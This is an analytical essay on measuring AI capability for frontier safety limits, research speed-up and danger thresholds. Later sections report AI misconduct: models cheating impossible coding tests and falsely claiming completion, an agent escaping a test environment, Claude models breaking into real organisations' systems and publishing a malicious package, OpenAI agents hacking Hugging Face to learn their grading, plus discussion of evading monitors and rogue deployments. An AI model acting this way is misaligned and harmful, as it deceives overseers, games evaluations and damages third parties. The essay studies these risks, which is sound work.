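On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, gave the proposal a broader purpose in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

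Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but it gives no obvious way to compare AI with people. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, already predicted the next token better than people do. By this measure, AI became superhuman long before it could do most human jobs, so the human level doesn't help decide where to stop developing superintelligence.

The essay also does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to developers that broke the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That description is fair because the essay commits no one to a limit, though a proposal for negotiation need not start with a number. Altman and Brockman also say that OpenAI paused training and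 testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, so it has stopped at least once without an agreed limit.

### Large gains at the same loss

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's loss figures in return. He agrees that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. He also considers loss an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

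Loss also has an advantage over training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because it reflects improvements in algorithms. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for regulating advanced models. But Anthropic used fewer operations to train most of its 2026 models, including some that were the most capable of their time, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Better algorithms had let the company do more with each operation. Tenobrus, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, prefers perplexity to compute for the same reason, but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for a limit.

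Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. His figures compare loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
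| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two companies measure loss on different data, so loss can only be compared between models from the same developer. OpenAI's models gained 22 index points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. If five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as they roughly did when Epoch AI launched the ECI, o3 could complete tasks about 20 times as long. Across the three Claude Sonnet models, the index rose by 10.5 points, also at nearly constant loss.

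The problem is worse with GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, and his proposal mentions other measurements. Kaplan's figures show how heavily the limit would have to rely on those other measurements. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's own graph. Pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was just a larger model, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time therefore came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz says that perplexity misses "at least half the picture" but still finds it highly useful.

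The relationship can also change in the other direction. 机器之心 reports that METR found no acceleration in the ECI to match the faster fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026. Models had previously gained many index points for each small improvement in loss, because most of the gains came from reinforcement learning, but they have gained fewer since. An estimate from the earlier period of which loss corresponds to a given index score would therefore be wrong for the later one.

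Loss and capability did improve together over longer periods. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.279 to 0.237 and the index rose by 39 points. But Anthropic also did more reinforcement learning over the same period, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gain came from that and how much from better pretraining.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A lower bound can help show whether AI has already reached the threshold of being useful enough for safety research. But a developer arguing that its model is below the threshold for causing a catastrophe needs an upper bound, which loss alone does not provide.

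### Differences in measurement and ways to cheat

Even without reinforcement learning, a shared limit would require developers to measure loss in the same way. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two equally good models each give a certain word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss is 4 bits. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its average loss is only 2 bits per token, although it predicted the word no better.

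Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem. Developers would still need a common set of test text that none of them had used in training, and a model that predicts code well might be worse at predicting conversation. Mowshowitz thinks it is fine at first if scores are comparable only within one developer's models. Such scores can track a developer's progress, but a common limit would need either a shared test or a separate number for each developer.

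Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should. According to 机器之心, they could change how they adjust the learning rate (the size of each change to the network) near the end of pretraining, add a different training objective, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these has to weaken the finished model, and customers do not pay for low loss, so raising it would do a developer almost no harm. To lower its score on a capability index, the developer would have to make the product worse or misreport the results, and an auditor is more likely to notice a false report than an inflated loss.

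This is a good argument for preferring the index, but a developer could also lower an index score by testing a model with poor prompts or without its usual tools. In Anthropic's comparison, the Claude models ran in their best internal configurations and the OpenAI models in public ones, so some of the differences between the two companies' models may come from elicitation.

In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) makes the more basic objection that predicting text well does not determine how an agent will behave once it has access to real systems. He would test models on tasks in isolated environments and check whether they stay within their permissions. Such tests would measure the danger more directly, but they would reveal little about abilities that nobody has thought to test, which is where Pachocki expects loss to help.

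### The incentive to use more reinforcement learning

Kaplan expects developers to respond to a limit on pretraining by applying very heavy reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper pretrained models, and perhaps by moving some ordinary text prediction into that later stage. He thinks this could be more dangerous than better pretraining. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with its own tasks and rewards, and a mistake in one reward can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways nobody intended. 机器之心 reports that faulty environments contributed to some recent alignment incidents.

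As evidence, Kaplan compares four models that went through later training together. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may explain its score. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. The comparison varies the pretrained model rather than the amount of reinforcement learning, so it does not show that heavier reinforcement learning would make any of the four worse.

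Better pretraining also carries a risk, since it lets models do more reasoning out of sight. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that monitor other models to improve too. Pachocki doubts that monitors would keep pace, and neither of them has evidence that settles the question. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train. Their models might then improve suddenly when the limit rose.

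### Two scales that rank models differently

Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against treating loss as a complete measure of capability, but the measure he compares it with is also a single number. GPT-4.5 is ahead of o3 on one scale and behind it on the other, so at least one of the scales must be a poor guide to some abilities. The comparison doesn't show which is the better guide to danger.

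The index has the advantage of reflecting what finished models can do, since those are the models people use. But general indices lean towards maths and reasoning, where reinforcement learning helps most, so the index may exaggerate o3's lead over GPT-4.5 in other kinds of work. o3 would probably be the more dangerous model if a catastrophe required long sequences of technical problem-solving, but GPT-4.5 might be if the catastrophe depended more on broad knowledge from pretraining. Only testing both models for the relevant dangerous abilities could show which is more dangerous.

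A developer could use both scales and stop development when a model reached a limit on either. That rule would have caught o3 on the index and GPT-4.5 on loss, and cheating would be harder because the developer would have to manipulate two measurements. It would still miss a model with one dangerously strong capability and unremarkable scores on both scales.

### Kaplan's set of measures

Kaplan goes further than adding a second scale. He would replace the single cap with several measures:

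- a general capability index for the model after all its training
- tests of whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it
- the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people remain involved

机器之心 reports that he would keep loss as an early warning. That role suits the main strength of loss, which is that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when there is no finished model for the other tests to assess.

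The last two measures concern loss of control more directly than prediction loss or the index does. A model that can evade monitoring has weakened a specific defence, whatever its general level of capability. The measure of AI research matters because that research affects how soon the next models arrive and how long people have to prepare for them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out related figures that the company already tracks, including how much AI research AI systems do and how well people oversee the company's agents. Kaplan's set has no separate measure for biological or cyber attacks, which a person could carry out with a model that never evades its monitors. It would therefore need to be used alongside other multi-measure schemes.

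To make the results trustworthy, Kaplan wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. He also supports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait a set number of days before using a new internal model for AI research, to leave time for testing. Evaluators need access to internal models because these can be well ahead of public ones. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, almost seven points above Fable 5.2, its strongest released model.

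## Which capabilities make AI useful for research

Kaplan proposes tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, which defines usefulness by AI's effect on the work. Test scores don't measure that effect directly. This matters for models with uneven capabilities, because a model may do most of a researcher's job very well and still be unable to finish a project. Its usefulness therefore depends on whether someone can cover its weaknesses.

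### Working with people and working alone

Suppose a research project has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model succeeds 99 per cent of the time at each of nine steps, such as writing code and running experiments, and 20 per cent of the time at the tenth, such as deciding what the results mean. If success at one step does not affect success at another, the model's chance of completing the project alone is 0.99⁹ × 0.20, or about 18 per cent. If a person who succeeds 95 per cent of the time takes over the weak step, the chance rises to 0.99⁹ × 0.95, or about 87 per cent.

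The model's average success rate across the ten steps is 91.1 per cent. An even model, with that rate at every step, would complete 39 per cent of projects alone, more than twice as many as the uneven one. But if the same person did one of its steps, the even model would complete 41 per cent, less than half as many as the uneven model with the same help. The average cannot show which model is more useful, because that depends on whether a person is there to help.

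Further progress in the model's strong areas would hardly change what it can do alone. Perfect performance at all nine strong steps would raise its overall success rate from 18 to 20 per cent, while doubling its success rate at the weak step would raise the overall rate to 37 per cent.

A person helping an AI has to know which step to take over. The consultants who advised a company on its brands did worse with GPT-4 than without it, presumably because some of them trusted a wrong answer when they could have worked out the right one themselves.

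A model that is unreliable at one step of a research task can sometimes still be useful if someone can recognise a good result. If each attempt at the step has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, a model that tries 14 times has a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem may fail in the same way every time. Even so, a weakness usually matters less when someone can check the result.

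### How the slowest step limits the gain

Suppose each of the ten steps takes a person one day, and AI does nine of them ten times faster. Those nine now take 0.9 days in total, while the person's step still takes a full day. The project takes 1.9 days instead of ten, so it is 5.3 times faster. Even if the AI did its nine steps instantly, the project could be only ten times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out the benefit of speeding up part of a program:

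speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster AI makes it. In the example, the person's step grows from 10 per cent of the project's time to 53 per cent. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate in its own research will likewise take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

Supervision reduces the gain further. If the person also spends a tenth of a day checking each of the AI's nine steps, the project takes 2.8 days and the speed-up falls to 3.6 times. Such checking is common. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

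Figures for one kind of work can therefore mislead readers about research as a whole. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, assuming each line of code was as good and concise as before.

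### Greenblatt's levels of research speed-up

Some researchers define usefulness by its effect rather than by listing the abilities that research requires. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2024) calls a system a "3x AI" if it helps a company make more powerful AI as much as having all its employees run three times faster would. Those faster employees are assumed to have only the AI systems that were public in January 2023. The definition gives the company a reasonable time, such as six months, to learn to use the new AI.

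Research labour that is three times faster does not make AI progress three times faster. Greenblatt assumes that two-fifths of progress comes from better software and that AI speeds up only that part. Researchers also have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. If *Y* is the speed-up of labour and *b* is the share of the extra speed lost to waiting, his estimate is:

overall speed-up = 3/5 + 2/5 × [1 + (*Y* − 1)(1 − *b*)]

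For a 3x AI with *b* at 25 per cent, this gives 1.6. He expects waiting to take a larger share as labour gets faster.

| Level | Greenblatt's rough guess at its ability | Overall speed-up of AI progress | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | A fairly junior engineer with vast knowledge and some glaring weaknesses | 1.6 | 4 hours |
| 10x AI | A median engineer at a top AI company, but somewhat less robust | 3.2 | 2 days |
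| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | A top human expert in virtually every field | Very unclear | Over a year |
| Very generally superhuman AI | Far beyond people at virtually all cognitive tasks | Too hard to predict | Too hard to predict |

A 3x AI can do some very stupid things and still qualify, because people work alongside it. The expert-dominating level is much stricter, requiring AI to beat top experts at virtually every task that a person can do remotely, while working at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much.

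Greenblatt later wrote that he wished he had included a level for AI that can fully automate AI research. He thinks this level is probably lower than the one for AI that dominates experts at everything, which might require a model to overcome every weakness it has relative to people, "including for things like vision". AI research may not need all of those abilities. The AI Futures Project would pause development at a level with almost the same name as the expert-dominating one, and relies on AI at that level to do alignment research. If that research needs little vision, AI could be good enough for it well before the pause.

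A reader of Greenblatt's post raised a different problem with the definition. Companies train reasoning models partly by using other AI models to generate data and mark answers, at a scale that employees could not match even if they worked faster. Greenblatt replied that he meant to count only work that employees would do or typically do. The reader then described a model that is mediocre at employees' usual work but so good at mass-producing training tasks that it causes very rapid progress. Under Greenblatt's measure, this model would count as not very useful. The reader suggested adding a second test, such as whether overall AI progress had become more than 1.5 times faster.

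### Cotra's three milestones

Greenblatt's scale measures how much AI helps people, at least until it makes them obsolete. Cotra instead asks how well AI would do without them. Writing on Planned Obsolescence in 2026, she sets out three milestones for any sector of the economy:

- Adequacy is the point at which AI could keep the sector going by itself at all, however slowly. Before then, removing the people stops production completely.
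- Parity is the point at which losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing the people.
- Supremacy is the point at which the sector would produce more without people. Chess has already got there, since a human partner only wastes a chess program's time.

Farming shows that a machine can be extremely useful without being adequate. Cotra thinks crop yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent if farmers gave up their machines, but if the farmers left, the tractors would sit idle.

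The uneven model in the ten-step example would count as adequate because its success rate is still 18 per cent without the person, compared with 87 per cent with the person. If the model always failed at its weak step, it could not complete any projects alone, however good it was at the other steps. One missing ability can therefore keep AI below adequacy even when it makes human researchers many times more productive.

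When Cotra set out the milestones, she thought AI had probably not reached adequacy in AI research. She expected that if teams of AI agents replaced all the researchers, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She was not sure, and noted that people would probably not notice when AI became adequate, since no company would hand over its research to a system that could barely do it. She guessed that AI would reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year.

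When a sector reaches parity, people could still be much better than AI at many important tasks. Cotra previously defined "full automation" of AI research as the point where the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and lose less than 25 per cent of its pace on relevant benchmarks. That threshold is only somewhat beyond parity, so even "fully automated" research could benefit from people covering some of AI's weaknesses.

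### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some experts see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Benchmarks cannot settle this disagreement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that models reproduced about 20 per cent of the results in one test of published research and saturated the test fifteen months later, but that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Outsiders need evidence from inside the companies to judge that.

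The most thorough independent evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

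The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choices made in the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

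Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Only part of capability growth comes from their work, so she estimates that better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so the labour speed-up has to be two to three squared, or four to nine. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for this, she estimates a labour speed-up of roughly ten, which she considers very uncertain.

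Greenblatt's older assumptions give a similar figure. If software accounts for two-fifths of progress, it must improve 3.5 times as fast to double overall progress, which by the square-root rule requires labour to be about 12 times as fast. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. But self-reports depend heavily on the question. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median speed-up of three times but an increase of only 1.4 to two times in the value of their work, and METR saw reasons to doubt even those figures.

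METR's result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Earlier, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI had made Anthropic's staff even four times faster. If Cotra's estimate is roughly right, today's systems have the effect of a 10x AI, although people still direct the research.

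A safety argument that considers only whether AI can replace researchers may miss such an effect. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

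### The human part of research at Google and OpenAI

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. People can stay involved even when AI saves a lot of time, as when a programmer spends two minutes correcting a change that would have taken a day. The finding of no significant overall acceleration is therefore better evidence against a large effect than continued human involvement is.

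A month later, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the term includes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could help greatly in this way without yet changing the overall trend, or its effect may have grown since the report.

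OpenAI's data show which parts of research people have handed over to AI agents. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. Agents did more of every kind of research work in August than in January, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. Researchers asked for technical support less often, and one team stopped holding sessions to help with experiments. But high-level planning still made up a minimal share of agents' output.

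Experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI had more computing power too, so agents may account for only part of the increase. The pattern resembles the ten-step example, with AI strong at building and running experiments while people choose the direction.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Researchers need technical skill and "taste", the ability to choose promising problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two separately from coding. In each of eight AI research tasks, the tested model described experiments, and a fixed coding agent ran them and reported the results. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one advanced AI chip. At least two of 24 human experts also did each task, with the same coding agent and limits.

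The score measures how efficiently a researcher uses experiments. If the best expert on a task needs 40 hours of computing to reach some result and a model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

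This is strong evidence that AI is no longer weak at every part of research judgement. The evidence is still narrow, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and designed tasks with quick, checkable results. The models were also getting much faster at reaching results that experts could reach, but their lead in the quality of the final result grew more slowly. That quality doubled relative to the experts' about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

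Models did worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. Anthropic built TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the final answers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. The task is also hard for people, since the experts agreed with other researchers only 53 per cent of the time before discussing their ratings.

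These two tests don't show that AI is good at capabilities research and bad at safety research. TasteVal tests how well a researcher investigates a given problem, and some of its tasks concern safety. TASTE tests the choice between proposals, and it marks answers against expert opinion rather than how the experiments turned out, so a model that correctly disagreed with the experts would lose marks.

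### Whether safety research needs different abilities

OpenAI expects that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Safety research and capabilities research involve much of the same work. Someone investigating why a model lies to its users has to write code, train models and analyse results, just like someone trying to improve its maths.

Success is often harder to judge in alignment research than in work on capabilities such as maths. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. It argues that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment. A developer who wants a model to be better at maths can train it, test it and try again, but cannot safely find out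 whether a powerful model would turn on people by giving it the chance. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal state, and then judge how much it shows about real behaviour.

They also have to combine the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer runs five tests, each with a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as one in five. The overall conclusion can be badly wrong even if nobody makes an error in any single test. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem when copies of one model do most of the research, because the copies have the same training and are likely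 to have the same blind spots.

The errors may also be hard to spot. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are likely to be those that people miss. Some will be unlike human mistakes. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues cite two less subtle examples from current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and in 29 per cent of attempts GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished.

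The argument applies even if the AI is not trying to sabotage anything. The problem also occurs outside AI. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, before correcting the mistake through further experiments. In alignment, the experiment that exposes a mistake might be the release of a dangerous model.

### Starting with research that experiments can test

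In 2025, Carlsmith proposed first automating the safety research that experiments can test. That work is easier to check, and its results could help people learn how to supervise AI on harder questions. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar plan, in which AI agents at first write code, run experiments, build test environments and monitor other models, while people choose the direction and judge what the results mean. Each generation of agents helps establish whether the next is safe, and the agents take over more of the research as people gain confidence in them.

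The early stage of this plan suits an uneven model because people do the steps the model is weak at. It could begin with current models, since agents already do a lot of experimental work, but human judgement would then limit the pace. If capabilities research has fewer steps that need human judgement, the same AI would speed it up more, and the abilities that safety research needs most could arrive late in the window or after it has closed.

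Experiments and judgement are also harder to separate than the plan implies. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent looking for dangerous behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the model does. Poor choices can make the whole experiment meaningless, and a person reviewing thousands of experiments may not notice that they all share one.

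To hand over the judgement as well, people would need to train AI on work they cannot mark reliably. One approach is to train it on similar tasks they can mark and hope the skill carries over. Another is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing versions of either approach are ready. They argue that success on tasks people can mark does not prove success on harder ones, and that checking each part separately can miss an assumption all the parts share.

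Capabilities research also has fuzzy tasks, such as deciding which ideas deserve a large training run, so the difference from safety research is one of degree. No one has yet measured this difference well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that would help show whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. METR's headline figure for Anthropic covers only capabilities research, mostly on tasks with clear answers, so the company's safety research could have sped up by much more or much less.

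## Which capabilities make AI dangerous

People who want to cause harm can make up for a model's weaknesses, just as a researcher can. An AI system acting against everyone's wishes has no one to do this for it, so it needs more abilities of its own. The danger from an uneven model therefore depends on the type of catastrophe and on who, if anyone, is using the model.

### What weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control require

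Someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon must find materials and equipment and do the physical work. A model can add expertise, including help when something goes wrong. Its uplift, meaning how much it raises what a person can do, depends on what that person lacks. An expert might need help in only one unfamiliar specialism. A model would need much broader abilities to help a novice succeed, because a novice needs help with almost everything, including knowing what to ask and noticing when an answer is wrong.

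Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who work with AI to people who work without it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's later statement that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. Those attempts suggest that some people want this help, but not that the models could have given them enough of it.

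A cyberattack requires less from people because all the work can take place on computers. The model has to find weaknesses in other people's systems, exploit them and adapt when an attempt fails. These skills are close to ordinary programming, and a computer can often check whether an attempt worked, so they suit the training that made models strong at coding. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which people chose the targets and made a handful of key decisions, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. Claude also falsely reported some successes, so the attackers still needed to check its results.

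AI can now do some of this without an attacker directing it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) single out cyberattacks as a danger with unusual properties that let AI agents act autonomously. They admit they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity because they had paid too little attention to jaggedness. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development in August after the model crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

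Loss of control requires the most from AI, because people would try to stop it. An AI system would have to plan over a long period, recognise when people were watching, hide its actions, obtain computing power and recover when people shut down part of its operation. It might not need a body, since it could pay people to do physical work or deceive them into doing it. It would also have to be inclined to act against human wishes, whereas in misuse a person supplies the intent.

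In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, reports that those agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which AI runs outside its developer's control, but could not have made them highly robust against people's attempts to end them.

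### When one spike is enough

Suppose a harmful plan requires several abilities, and that it needs ability *i* at level *r*ᵢ. The model's level is *m*ᵢ and the attacker's is *h*ᵢ. If the two divide the work perfectly, they can carry out the plan when

max(*m*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ) ≥ *r*ᵢ for every ability *i*.

A model acting alone needs *m*ᵢ ≥ *r*ᵢ for every ability. With invented numbers, the two conditions can rank models very differently:

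| Ability | Level required | Attacker | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | 80 | 30 | 90 | 70 |
| Planning | 60 | 75 | 40 | 70 |
| Avoiding detection | 60 | 70 | 20 | 70 |

The even model averages 70 and the uneven one 50, but only the uneven model can help this attacker succeed, because it has the technical skill the attacker lacks. Neither model could carry out the plan alone, but the even model is much closer. It needs only 10 more points of technical skill, while the uneven one needs 20 more in planning and 40 more in avoiding detection. The risk of misuse therefore depends on how strong a model is in the abilities attackers lack, while the risk from a model acting alone depends on its weakest ability among those the plan requires.

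The formula makes cooperation look easier than it is. An attacker who cannot recognise a wrong answer may do worse with the model's help, as some of the consultants did with GPT-4. But AI systems can also make up for each other's weaknesses. If one model were good at planning and another at hacking, a system that combined them might meet the condition for acting without people even if neither model met it alone.

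Carlsmith's earlier work on power-seeking AI focuses on systems that have advanced capabilities, can make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. But a human could supply the planning and the understanding. The people behind Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, chose its target and spent years preparing, while the malware had no goals or strategy of its own. A government or group with a much more capable tool could do far more damage, perhaps even seize lasting power, before any AI system could plan a takeover itself.

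A human and a machine that plan together have all of Carlsmith's properties as a team, but the defences that work against them differ from those that work against a machine acting alone. Police can investigate a human attacker, and a developer can refuse to serve one, but neither measure stops a system that has no human accomplice. The possible harm may also differ, because a person can direct only so many AI systems at once, and that limit would not apply to systems that direct themselves.

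### Whether uneven models are safer

Morris and colleagues suggest that uneven capabilities could lower some risks and raise others. A highly uneven model may be a specialist that needs people to fill the gaps when it carries out a complex plan across several fields. They argue that such a model poses less risk of escaping control than one with more even capabilities, partly because people would probably oversee it more closely.

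They also describe a "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish folklore. A model that is superhuman at coding or science but has a poor grasp of context could pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences, and cause a serious accident. The two arguments are compatible, because a model that does not understand its situation would find it hard to plan a takeover but could do damage by mistake for the same reason.

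Depending on people can make a model safer only if those people are paying attention. Someone who approves every step without reading it supplies the abilities the model lacks but exercises no control. Dependence also offers no protection if the person supplying those abilities is the attacker.

Morris and colleagues also doubt that one narrow skill is often enough for a catastrophe, because planning a biological attack or exploiting a computer system combines reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. This is a good reason not to treat every spike as an emergency, especially when the likely user is a novice. It applies less to an expert attacker who already has most of the other skills. They think a rising floor may be a sign that a model is becoming able to carry out complex plans. They offer no data on how jaggedness relates to actual harm and call for research on it.

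### The break-ins of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 provide some of that evidence. Anthropic disclosed three of them on July 30, after checking 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and later found a fourth. In each one, a Claude model had to retrieve a piece of information from a fictional target in a cybersecurity exercise. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

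In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. It published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used what it obtained from one of those systems to enter a real company's database. The damage could have been much worse, but Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to inspect them, and the repository removed the package within an hour.

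The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether the internet it had reached was real and concluded that it was a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns from points in the same episode.

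Models from other developers also broke into real systems. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. They consider such incidents mainly security failures, because known methods for controlling agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic also believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four incidents.

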